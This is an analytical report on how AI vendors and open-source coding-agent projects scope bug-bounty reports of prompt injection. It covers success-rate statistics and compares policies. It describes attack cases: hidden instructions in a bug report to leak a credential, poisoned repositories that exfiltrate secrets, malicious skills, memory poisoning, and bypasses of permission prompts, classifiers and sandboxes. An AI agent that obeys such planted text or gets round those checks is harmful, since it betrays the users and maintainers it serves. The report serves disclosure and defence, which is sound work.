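OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of some injections that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time, but it does not have to break a security promise. The announcement mentions browser agents, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", but not OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that researchers may use only their own test accounts as victims.

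The threshold makes triage practical. If an attack works half the time, three attempts will produce at least one success with a probability of 87.5%, so staff can confirm it quickly. But a less reliable attack can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

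1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack with a 20% success rate falls far short of OpenAI's threshold, yet an attacker who tries it ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can make it overestimate the success rate of repeated attacks. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the security firm Gray Swan measured success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The gap probably exists because an average combines situations in which the model is easy to fool with others in which it almost never fails, and repetition does little in the second kind. The formula therefore suits repeated runs of one attack against one unchanged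 set-up better than it suits published averages.

It is also difficult to show that an attack meets the threshold. Suppose that a researcher runs an attack ten times and it works five times. The observed rate, p, is 50%, but the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, which Zhu and colleagues also use, gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

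If an attack succeeds in five of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 24% to 76%. Even eight successes in ten give an interval of 49% to 94%, so the true rate could still be just below the 50% threshold. With 50 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 40–60%. An attack with a true rate of 40% will succeed at least five times in ten trials about 37% of the time, so a strict cut-off after ten trials would depend heavily on luck. OpenAI's announcement does not specify a number of trials.

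The same caution applies when a maker cannot reproduce a report. If an injection fails in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 28%.

### Measured success rates

Published success rates against coding agents range from 0% to 100%, mainly because researchers have tested different attacks, models and products. The lowest rates come from studies with many attackers or recent models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) analysed a public competition with 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its visible reply met the scenario's conditions, such as hiding the attack from the user. The table compares the result with those of other studies.

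| Source | Design | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nakibly and Babo | One replay of each of 43 real attacks from GitHub on five models, with simulated tools | 19% on GPT-5.6 Luna, a small and fast model; 0% on the other four |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,920 runs of Codex with GPT-5.4 in 20 real repositories with poisoned files; success meant that a secret reached a test server | 8.6% when fixing a bug, 14.8% when adding a feature, 24.9% when installing the project, 45.5% when running tests |
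| Singh and colleagues | 696 malicious issues on six combinations of agent and model | 66.5% |
| *CARI* | The same attacks on a simple research agent and on commercial products | GPT-5.4-mini: 84.7% in mini-SWE-agent, 61.3% in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.5: 98.0% in mini-SWE-agent, 58.7% in Claude Code |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Public competition; many people attacking 13 models | 2.51% in coding scenarios |
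| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 against attacks that had worked on several other models | 0.3% in coding scenarios after 15 attempts |

The replays by Nakibly and Babo are the best evidence about real attacks. One attack, in July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report on Google's Gemini CLI but contained hidden instructions for the project's own agent to expose an access credential. Such attacks are rare, at about one in 3.3 million items, though more than half target a maintainer's own triage, review or build agent. Seven of the eight that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna targeted agents that sort new issues, a job for which projects tend to choose small, fast models. The experiment recorded only each model's first response, so it may understate how often attacks that need several steps succeed. Zero successes in 43 replays is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

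In 22 of the 43 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer, so it completed neither the attack nor the legitimate task. When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments before the models read the issues, no attack worked on any model. That fix changes the harness, and it would also delete the hidden notes that projects write for their own agents.

The 66.5% found by Singh and colleagues is better evidence of what is possible than of what is common. All the malicious issues were based on six original issues in two repositories, the agents received a single task prompt, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, the newest of its models in the test.

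In the poisoned repositories studied by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker could change any file, and the files contained harmful code as well as persuasive text. When the user asked Codex to run the tests, running them could trigger the attack. The 45.5% success rate therefore includes cases in which the model may not have followed any planted instruction. Under the boundary test, running the tests was authorised, so the researcher would have to show that some other limit failed, such as a sandbox that should have blocked the connection to the attacker's server.

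*CARI* shows how much the harness affects whether an attack succeeds. With the same model and the same attacks, moving from the research agent to a commercial product cut the success rate by 23 percentage points in one case and 39 in the other. Some attacks still worked every time in every product, but two that openly involved sensitive permissions or access keys stopped working. The products may have resisted the actions themselves or only the suspicious wording.

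Low attack success rates on one kind of task do not carry over to another. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that many of the high published rates came from models no longer in service. None of its 140 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a web browser succeeded, which puts the upper limit of the 95% interval at 2.6%. On a coding benchmark, however, malicious skills (reusable instruction files that agents load) succeeded against the same two models up to 100% of the time.

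Anthropic's 0.3% figure is for a much newer model and measures resistance to a fixed set of attacks. The company warns that such sets can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks but fail against new ones.

### What to record in a report

A report on an injection should therefore give the exact model and version, and the researcher should check which model actually answered. In Anthropic's test, roughly half of Fable 5.1's coding runs fell back to an older model, Opus 4.8, after a safety classifier intervened. The harness and its version matter just as much, as the drop between mini-SWE-agent and the commercial products shows. The report should also include the permission mode, the sandbox, any connected tools and the reasoning mode. It should quote the user's task word for word, since the same poisoned repository was five times as dangerous when the user asked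 Codex to run the tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug.

The researcher should then report the number of trials, including failed ones, and the number of successes. The report should define success, because a model requesting a harmful tool call is a lesser result than the harness executing it. Control runs without the planted text are also worthwhile. Nakibly and Babo counted an action as a success only if the model did not take it after they removed the hidden text, which excluded things the agent would have done anyway.

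In the invented case, the researcher might report that the agent changed the build file without asking in 9 of 20 runs with the stranger's paragraph and in none of 20 runs without it. The interval for the true rate is about 26% to 66%. This might not satisfy a 50% rule, but it gives the maker a result it can test. If the true rate is 45%, five attempts to reproduce the behavior would all fail only about 5% of the time, so a maker that sees five failures should look for a difference in version or settings before it closes the report.

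## Where do the large vendors draw the line?

The large vendors would probably respond differently to a report that an agent changed a build file without asking. GitHub and Anthropic mainly consider whether the agent skipped a confirmation or escaped a limit. OpenAI has a security programme for such flaws and a separate safety programme that pays for reports of some harmful prompt injections even if no limit failed. Google offers rewards for reports of harmful prompt injections in one coding product but has listed some as known issues in another. Cursor considers customers responsible for the repositories and other content they bring into the product.

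### GitHub and Microsoft

GitHub's rules for Copilot cover its public features, including Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, and the Copilot coding agent, which works on an issue in GitHub's cloud and opens a pull request when it finishes. Features not yet available to the public are out of scope. The page with these rules is undated, but GitHub changed its rewards on 27 July 2026.

GitHub does not reward reports that show only that untrusted content can influence or redirect Copilot's output, even if the user could not see the planted text. An injection may earn a reward if it has a concrete security impact. GitHub's examples are gaining greater privileges, bypassing an authorisation rule or policy, exposing data from another customer or repository, and acting without a confirmation the product requires.

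A second exclusion covers changes that the user accepts. If Copilot describes a change and the user approves it or runs the result, GitHub treats the outcome as the user's decision. This applies to build files, configuration and scripts as well as ordinary code. To earn a reward, the researcher must show Copilot applying or executing the change "without the confirmation that step normally requires". It is not entirely clear how "normally" applies to automatic modes. GitHub probably means the confirmation required in the user's chosen mode, in which case an edit made with confirmations switched off would not qualify, but a researcher could argue that it means the confirmation required under the default settings.

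GitHub rewards two kinds of finding about its coding agent: that the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside its assigned repository, or that its changes land on a protected branch without the required review. GitHub considers it normal for the agent to read the assigned repository's code and workflow files or run its setup steps. A report that a collaborator can direct the agent is ineligible, because anyone with permission to assign issues can also assign the agent. A report that an issue's title or body steers the agent within its own repository is also ineligible.

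The rules for GitHub's MCP server place more responsibility on the maker of the connected agent. GitHub describes each tool's description and labels, such as "read-only", as advisory information rather than a control it enforces. It will consider a reward only if the server returns data that the user's credentials should not reach or performs an action that they should not permit. If another company's agent leaks a private repository through the server, the researcher would therefore have to find a protection that the company promised but its harness failed to provide.

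Microsoft owns the Copilot Chat extension and Copilot's inline suggestions in the code editor VS Code, and GitHub sends reports about both to Microsoft's bounty programme. A researcher therefore can't tell from the Copilot name where to report a flaw. If the same planted comment makes both Copilot CLI and Copilot Chat skip a confirmation, the researcher has to report it to both companies, and GitHub's eligibility rules apply only to the Copilot CLI report.

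GitHub's July changes cut public rewards by at least half at every level of severity. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), the public programme now pays $250 for a low-severity flaw, $2,000 for a medium one, $5,000 for a high one and $10,000 for a critical one, which used to earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more. A permanent, invitation-only VIP programme pays $1,000, $7,500, $20,000 and at least $30,000 for the same four levels, at least three times the public rewards.

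Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes* (2026) reports that researchers need one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings to qualify for GitHub's VIP programme. Newcomers may submit up to four reports while they build a record on HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme. GitHub says it made the changes because of a sharp rise in reports that show no real security impact, including some about findings that its published exclusions already cover. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to read those exclusions and build a working demonstration before submitting.

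These rules do not cover most of the open-source code that GitHub publishes. For that code, GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* directs researchers to the SECURITY.md file in the relevant repository.

### Anthropic

On 7 May 2026 Anthropic published rules for its HackerOne bounty, which cover Claude Code. These were still the latest rules in a June copy of the programme's record, though Anthropic may have revised them since. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) closed its separate disclosure programme and directed all reports to the bounty. The older programme covered Anthropic's internet-facing systems, applications and websites, which did not clearly include an agent running on a developer's own machine. Researchers who do not want payment now also report through the bounty, and they can submit through a direct form.

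The May policy has no rule that names prompt injection. Anthropic limits the bounty to its infrastructure and code. It excludes problems with what a model says, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), harmful content and false statements, and invites people to email those to a different address. A researcher who reports an injection therefore has good reason to describe what the harness did wrong, because a report that the model obeyed a hidden comment could look like a complaint about the model's responses.

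In the mode that accepts edits without asking, Claude Code can change any file in the working folder, and other software on the machine may later execute some of those files. Anthropic explicitly considers this the responsibility of the user who enabled the mode and does not count it as a vulnerability. The exclusion covers only the working folder, so a researcher could still report an automatic edit to a file outside it.

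The rule does not mention auto mode, Claude Code's current default. Anthropic's reason for excluding automatic edits doesn't apply to a default setting, because users who never changed it haven't enabled anything. A researcher who bypasses auto mode's classifier cannot tell from the May policy whether Anthropic would accept the report.

Anthropic still welcomes reports of ways to make Claude Code run a command without its permission prompt, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates. The company expects a broader repair, now in progress, to fix these flaws together. This is closer to what Elad Meged recommends than a bounty for each bypass, but it is less attractive to other researchers, who can prove that a new bypass works and receive nothing. The policy gives no date for completing the repair. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying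 cause.

Anthropic classifies flaws in GitHub Actions, the build-pipeline service on which its agent for repositories runs, as "non-core" unless the researcher shows that they affect something it treats as core. Products in research preview or beta are non-core only for the first month after release, even if they keep that label for longer. Non-core flaws presumably earn smaller rewards, but the policy gives no amounts.

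Anthropic may pay $100 when a report leads it only to describe a risk in its documentation, or when it coordinates a repair that another company makes. Under the boundary test, the documentation helps decide which later reports count. If a researcher reports that a mode allows more than users expect, Anthropic may publish a warning, and could then cite it when rejecting the next report of the same behaviour. The warning still helps users who read it.

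Every report needs a working demonstration and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic may close theoretical or false reports from automated scanners or AI. It promises to acknowledge each submission within three business days.

### OpenAI

OpenAI runs two bounty programmes, one for security and one, launched on 25 March 2026, for safety. Reports of flaws that let someone use features or data beyond their permissions go to the security programme. The safety programme covers other risks of harm or abuse. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may move a report from one programme to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem.

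A researcher who chooses the wrong form may still get an answer, but transferring the report to the other programme could change what the researcher has to prove. In the security programme, a broken permission would probably matter more than the success rate, because OpenAI announced its 50% rule only for the safety programme's injection category.

OpenAI's safety programme covers Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It also covers connectors and MCP integrations that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP to follow the terms of the other companies involved. The top reward is $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems with a clear recommended fix.

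According to ITPro, OpenAI requires that a reported problem lie in the design or implementation of an active product and that clear steps be able to address it. The second condition may be the hardest for an injection report to meet. OpenAI will not pay for requests for general improvements, and a recommendation to train the model to ignore hostile text could easily count as one. A researcher would do better to recommend a change to the harness, such as requiring confirmation before the agent sends a file to an unfamiliar address.

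OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join them. It may also reward a flaw outside the programme's categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

### Google

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the programme put rewards for security flaws and for abuse under a single set of rules. Google asks people to report harmful or unsafe content through the product's feedback function, which records the model version and the user's context.

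Google's AI bug bounty programme has eight categories. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the most serious is what Google calls "rogue actions", attacks that change a victim's account or data in a way that clearly harms security. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives one of Google's examples, an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. Another is an injection that makes an AI product summarise someone's email and send the summary to the attacker.

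Press reports appear to disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it among the exclusions, with jailbreaks and alignment issues, while TechRadar lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. Google's examples suggest that both can be right. The exclusion probably applies to direct injection, in which users type text into their own session and get a reply the model should not give. If a stranger uses injected text to change a victim's data or send it elsewhere, Google can reward the discovery of that result, and treats the injection as the way the attack was delivered.

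Google's rewards depend on the product's tier. The flagship tier covers Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Jules, Google's cloud coding agent, is in the standard tier with AI Studio and the remaining Workspace applications, and most other AI features are in a third tier. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data can earn $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting an attack that steals sensitive data can earn $15,000 in either tier. Bonuses for originality and report quality can raise the top payment to $30,000.

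Another category covers lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment. This could matter for coding agents, since planted text can make an agent change its own rules files. Google would still have to decide whether a rules file in a developer's repository is part of the AI environment.

Google's other coding tools, such as Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, fall under different rules. In November 2025 Willison noted that Google's page on Antigravity listed data theft and code execution by injection through its browser agent as known issues, which made reports about them ineligible for a reward. Google said it was working on them. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) quotes the page as saying that Google does want a report if the terminal's automatic execution policy is off. A command that runs without asking under that setting ignores the user's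 choice. CyberScoop reports that Google paid a bounty for an injection that bypassed Antigravity's Secure Mode, a stricter setting.

Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, is open source, and Google's reward programme for open-source software has been partly closed since 1 October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through the programme after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. Google may still accept reports about some Cloud repositories through its Cloud programme. For other reports, it suggests its other reward programmes or the one that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. It promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

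The pause applies to product vulnerabilities, while the open-source programme has also paid for flaws in repository settings and supply-chain components. This distinction could affect attacks like the one in July 2026, which used a false bug report to target the agent that handled Gemini CLI's own issues. A weakness in how Google configured that agent might count as a repository or supply-chain flaw and remain eligible, but one in the Gemini CLI program that developers install looks more like a product vulnerability, so the researcher would need another programme.

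According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long. Google attributes the longer reports to researchers using AI agents to write them as well as to find flaws. This growth helps explain why Google and GitHub have both restricted submissions, but a restriction based on volume also shuts out people with valid reports. GitHub still accepts a newcomer's first few reports, while Google has temporarily closed a whole category of reports to everyone.

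### Cursor

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and SpaceX bought the company in June 2026. Cursor's security page gives an email address for vulnerability reports, which Cursor promises to acknowledge within five business days. The security firm Mindgard describes a private bounty programme on HackerOne, which it could join only after Cursor invited it.

The clearest public account of the scope of Cursor's bug bounty comes from its dispute with Mindgard. In July 2026 a Cursor spokesperson told The Stack (*Cursor says seven month unresolved bug is not its responsibility*) that the company follows a "shared responsibility model". Customers choose which repositories, prompts, external content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for managing trust in those inputs. Cursor said Mindgard's finding was outside the bounty because it depended on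 malicious or compromised input.

Taken literally, this excludes most indirect injections. The developer in the hypothetical case chose to give her agent a stranger's issue, but she did not know what the issue contained. Cursor's position is more persuasive for an MCP server, which a customer can investigate before installing, than for an issue that anyone can file in a public repository.

One of the controls is Workspace Trust. When a customer enables it, Cursor opens untrusted folders in a restricted mode that stops malicious repositories from running code automatically. An organisation can enforce the setting on all its computers. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor recommends it to customers whose threat model includes malicious repositories. That group arguably includes every developer who regularly downloads strangers' code, so requiring customers to enable the control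 will leave out some of the people who need it.

A control like this also gives researchers a boundary to test, because Cursor has broken its promise if code runs in an untrusted folder despite the restriction. But Cursor did not fully accept a report of code that ran before the user had granted trust. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed the flaw in three days and then closed the report as "informative". Cursor also released a fix for the Mindgard finding in August, so its bounty decisions are a poor guide to what it will fix.

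### The same flaw at different vendors

The table compares the vendors' coding products. A dash means that the rules and statements described above do not cover the point. Microsoft has no row because GitHub's rules only direct reports to Microsoft's programme.

| Product and date | Injection rule | User approval | Automatic modes | Top reward | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot; rules undated, rewards from 27 July 2026 | Needs a concrete security impact | Changes the user accepts are ineligible | No separate rule; the agent must skip a confirmation that the step normally requires | $10,000; at least $30,000 for a critical flaw in the VIP programme | – |
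| Anthropic's Claude Code; 7 May 2026 | None by name; jailbreaks are out of scope | Ways around the permission prompt are welcome but probably duplicates | Automatic edits in the working folder are the user's responsibility | – | Acknowledgement within 3 business days |
| OpenAI's Codex, safety programme; 25 March 2026 | Must cause harm or leak sensitive data, and work at least half the time | – | – | $7,500 | – |
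| Google's Jules; 6 October 2025 | Must change a victim's data, leak sensitive information or have another listed effect | Leaks without the user's approval are eligible | – | $15,000 before bonuses | "Promptly", with no number of days |
| Google's Antigravity; known-issues page as quoted in November 2025 and March 2026 | Data theft and code execution through the browser agent are known issues | – | Google wants a report if automatic terminal execution is off | – | "Promptly", with no number of days |
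| Cursor; security page undated, scope statement from July 2026 | Malicious input that the customer brings in is outside the bounty | Customers decide what to trust | – | – | Acknowledgement within 5 business days |

In the invented case, the agent changed the build file without the promised approval prompt in 9 of 20 runs (45%). GitHub could reward this, because the agent acted without a required confirmation. OpenAI's safety programme probably would not, because 45% is just below its threshold, but the flaw might qualify for the security programme because the prompt was missing. At Anthropic, the result could depend on which action the researcher emphasised. A report about pushing the change to the repository might be a duplicate, because pushing involves running a command and Anthropic is already repairing flaws of that kind. A report about the file edit alone might do better, because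 Anthropic's warning about duplicates does not mention file edits. Cursor could reply that the developer chose to bring in the issue.

If the developer had switched on automatic edits before the agent changed the file, Anthropic would reject the report, and GitHub probably would too. OpenAI might still accept it under its safety programme if the attack worked often enough and the changed file caused material harm. This is the clearest practical difference between judging a report by whether a limit was broken and judging it by harm. However, OpenAI does not explain in its announcement whether it would count against the researcher that the user chose an automatic mode.

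The vendors also disagree about how to treat attacks that steal a secret the agent had permission to read. GitHub would not reward a report about its MCP server if the server had stayed within the user's permissions. OpenAI's safety programme covers attacks that leak a user's sensitive information. Google offers up to $15,000 for such a leak from Jules, but in November 2025 its list of known issues would have ruled out a reward if the secret had leaked through the browser agent in Antigravity, another of its coding products.

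The vendors may differ in how much they pay for flaws involving an agent in a build pipeline. GitHub's coding agent runs in GitHub Actions, and GitHub particularly wants researchers to report ways of reaching another repository from there. Anthropic accepts reports of flaws in its own GitHub Actions but classes them as non-core by default. To get the higher classification, a researcher has to trace the attack from the pipeline to a core Anthropic asset without exploiting the flaw further than the proof requires.

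## How do open-source agent projects write their policies?

Open-source agent projects disagree most about whether an approval prompt is a security boundary and whether a prompt injection can ever be a vulnerability. OpenCode, a coding agent, doesn't treat its approval prompts as a security boundary. OpenClaw, an agent platform that can run commands and edit files, excluded every prompt injection in February 2026 but later began to accept reports of those that get past one of its limits. Both projects have made reporting harder because they received so many AI-written reports.

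### The usual SECURITY.md

The policy normally sits in a SECURITY.md file in the repository's main, docs or .github folder. In *Adding a security policy to your repository*, GitHub asks maintainers only to list the versions they support and explain how to report a vulnerability. *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain* (2025), a study of Python packages, found that policies can also cover response times, publication preferences and scope, and that maintainers most often prefer to receive reports by email.

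CodeWhale's *Security Policy* is a good example of a full policy from a small open-source coding agent. The maintainer patches only the latest stable release. Reporters should use a private GitHub form or email, never a public issue, and should describe the flaw, its impact, the steps to reproduce it, and the affected versions and configuration. The maintainer aims to acknowledge a report within 48 hours, assess it within five days, and patch a critical flaw within 14 days of the assessment. The policy also lists what is in and out of scope.

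The response times in these policies are targets, but they help reporters tell a slow project from an unresponsive one. The open-source agent Cline, for example, left a report unanswered. OpenCode lets reporters send an email if nobody acknowledges their report within six business days.

GitHub's private vulnerability reporting is a separate feature that a maintainer has to switch on. GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* explains that anyone can then send the maintainers a private report through a form displayed below the project's policy. The form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and an impact statement. GitHub adds the reporter to a draft advisory as a collaborator, and the reporter and maintainers can work on a fix in a temporary private copy of the code. If a SECURITY.md directs people to this form but the maintainer hasn't enabled the feature, reporters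 have no private way to submit a report.

Maintainers can replace the standard questions with their own, as GitHub's *Configuring private vulnerability reporting for a repository* describes. An agent project has good reason to do so, because the standard form has no questions about the model, the permission mode or the number of failed attempts. A custom form also applies to reports submitted through GitHub's API, where GitHub does not enforce the standard form. Maintainers should check their notification settings, since GitHub alerts them to a new report only if those settings allow it.

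### How many projects have a policy?

The best measurements of how many open-source projects have a security policy are old. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (2023) found a policy in 7% of about 173,000 popular projects. In a smaller sample of 2,040 projects, the top 60 in each of 34 programming languages, 17% had one.

More recent evidence is indirect. Kanaji et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, collected 3,323 closed GitHub issues that mentioned SECURITY.md and classified a random sample of 711. In 79.5% of these, someone asked the project to add the file. People notice when the file is missing, but this sample can't be used to estimate how often it is missing.

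Private reporting has spread much faster. GitHub's *Private vulnerability reporting now generally available* (2023) reported more than 180,000 repositories with the feature, and its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) reported more than 1.7 million by June 2026. An organisation can enable the feature for many repositories at once, so these totals may include projects whose maintainers have not thought about scope.

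No study appears to have counted how many coding-agent projects have a policy. The closest figures are in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which covers 100 MCP server projects on GitHub. Those projects had published 25 security advisories between them, and a keyword search found 147 issues that mentioned security or vulnerabilities. Some of those issues were probably public reports of flaws, but the search would also have caught ordinary discussion.

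### OpenCode: prompts without a boundary

OpenCode used to start a local web server automatically and without a password, and any website the user visited could run commands through it, according to GitLab's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026). The researcher who found this serious flaw reported it to an unmonitored address from a different repository. A maintainer later blamed this on the lack of a proper SECURITY.md in the main repository.

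OpenCode's *Security* now includes a short threat model. The agent has no sandbox. It asks for confirmation before it runs commands or writes files, but the maintainers say this is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing and is "not designed to provide security isolation". They advise anyone who needs isolation to run OpenCode in a container or virtual machine.

The policy excludes five kinds of report, with a line of explanation for each. Sandbox escapes are out of scope because there is no sandbox. MCP servers that the user configures are outside the project's trust boundary. Malicious configuration files are excluded because users control their own configuration. The other two exclusions cover access to the server once a user has switched it on and what model providers do with the data they receive.

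This changes the result of the boundary test. In the invented case, the agent skipped an approval prompt described in its documentation. OpenCode's documentation also describes a prompt before the agent writes files, so a researcher could argue that a missing prompt is a defect. The maintainers could agree and fix it but still deny that it was a vulnerability, because they never offered the prompt as protection. They have already closed at least one report by citing their threat model.

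A careful user can learn from OpenCode's candid policy that approval prompts are not enough and that she should add isolation herself. The policy is less useful to a researcher, because it doesn't mention prompt injection and most harmful injections against a coding agent end in a command, a file change or a call to a connected tool, all of which OpenCode treats as the user's responsibility to contain. Only flaws like the old server fault, which an attacker could exploit even if the user had made no risky choices, clearly remain reportable.

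### OpenClaw: from a ban on injection reports to a boundary test

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 February, listed three things as out of scope: exposing the product to the public internet, using it in ways the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". Read literally, the last entry excluded an injection that broke out of a working sandbox. The release of 22 February still had that entry, along with two new exclusions, for operators who share one installation without trusting each other and for attacks that require write access to the agent's own files.

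A later version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* excludes prompt injections only if they do not bypass a security boundary. It lists the boundaries: trust in the host machine and its configuration, authentication, tool policy, sandboxing and command approval. It also includes a sentence that many vendors' rules lack: "The model/agent is not a trusted principal." This means the harness should not rely on the model's requests to reflect what the user wants.

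*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), an advisory OpenClaw published in May 2026, describes a flaw in a guard meant to stop the model from changing sensitive settings. The guard relied on a hand-written list of forbidden settings, and the product had gained new settings that nobody added to the list. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore make lasting changes to how commands ran or where credentials went. OpenClaw rated the flaw high severity, even though only the owner's agent could use the affected tool, because the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator. The fix replaced this list with a short list of permitted settings, so new settings are protected by default.

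Under the February policy, the maintainers could have dismissed the same finding as a prompt injection. OpenClaude, another open-source coding agent, also has a threat model that treats the model as untrusted. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Openclaude package* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaude's harness, which let the model decide whether a command should run outside the sandbox. This would be a convenience in a project that trusts its model, but under OpenClaude's threat model it is a vulnerability, because an attacker who manipulates the model can run commands outside the sandbox.

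OpenClaw's boundary test does not clearly cover attacks on the agent's memory. The agent keeps notes in ordinary files and reads them in later sessions. The policy treats these files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them has already got past the operator's defences. But the agent can edit them too, so a stranger without direct access to the machine might send a message that leads it to save a false note in them. The policy does not make clear whether this would be an excluded attack on trusted files or a reportable attack by an untrusted model.

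The later policy asks much more of reporters. They must supply eight items, including a severity assessment, a technical reproduction, the demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix the flaw. For the fastest handling they should also give the exact file, function and lines, show that the attack works on a current version, connect the impact to a documented boundary, and explain why no exclusion applies. Below this comes a list of common false positives, such as:

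- injections that cross no boundary;
- features that the operator is meant to have, presented as attacks;
- actions by an authorised user, presented as a gain in privileges;
- scanner findings about code that does not exist.

These requirements suit a flaw in the harness, which can be traced to a specific file and line, but they suit a prompt injection less well because the model is part of the cause. The detailed checklist includes OpenClaw's version but not the model's name or the injection's success rate.

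OpenClaw also has a trust page, where it writes, "Nothing is out of scope." The page extends the security programme to third-party plugins, the skills marketplace and the project's own procedures. This seems to contradict SECURITY.md, but the page probably describes what the project intends to review, while SECURITY.md describes which reports it will accept. A reporter could easily miss the difference because both documents give instructions for reporting.

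The two documents also conflict on bounties. SECURITY.md rules out a bounty programme and any budget for paid reports, while the trust page offers to consider bounties for serious findings case by case. The trust page promises to acknowledge every complete report within 48 hours, but its table allows 14 days for a first response to a low-severity report. The page also includes a safe harbour and a promise of credit. Neither is in SECURITY.md, so a researcher who reads only the repository will miss both assurances.

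### Smaller projects, thin policies and forks

Some smaller projects accept injection reports more readily. CodeWhale's scope includes remote code execution "through crafted prompts or model responses", as well as sandbox escapes, leaked credentials and unauthorised use of MCP tools. It excludes theoretical injection attacks that nobody has demonstrated in CodeWhale. The policy doesn't specify whether a report still qualifies if the user approved the command, which is the distinction GitHub and Anthropic use.

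AgentOps' *Security Policy*, for a set of Claude Code plugins, covers injection flaws in the project's own skill and agent definitions, and rates an injection that steals secrets as critical. It directs reports about Claude Code or the model's general behaviour to Anthropic. The policy is thorough, with a safe harbour and a table of severities, but its contact address cannot receive mail, so reporters will get no answer. It is a "noreply" address of the kind GitHub gives developers to hide their real one.

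A wide scope creates little work for a small project while few people are looking for vulnerabilities in it. CodeWhale's hall of fame for reporters is still empty, so its maintainer has not yet had to apply the scope rule to hundreds of claims, as OpenClaw has.

Apache Magpie is an agent framework that runs inside other makers' harnesses. In its threat model, the model provider's infrastructure is trusted, and the harness's maker is responsible for defects in the harness's sandbox. This helps researchers decide where to report a vulnerability, but they still have to work out whether the sandbox failed or Magpie configured it badly.

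An open-source project backed by a company may have a very short policy. Kilo's *Security Disclosure* (2026) covers the company's website, editor extensions, command-line agent and two source repositories on a single page. It adopts HackerOne's standard terms for safe harbour, coordinated disclosure and ineligible findings, and gives an email address. It does not indicate whether Kilo regards a skipped approval prompt as a vulnerability.

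| Project | Approval prompts | Prompt injection | Sandbox escapes | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Help the user stay aware; not a security boundary | Not mentioned | Out of scope; there is no sandbox | Reporter may email after 6 business days without an acknowledgement |
| OpenClaw, later policy | Command approvals count as a boundary against injection | Out of scope unless it crosses a boundary | In scope if the sandbox was on; it is off by default | 48 hours for complete reports |
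| CodeWhale | No general rule | In scope if it leads to code execution | In scope | 48 hours |
| AgentOps | No rule | In scope in the project's own definitions | No rule | 48 hours |
| Kilo | No rule | No rule | No rule | No deadline |

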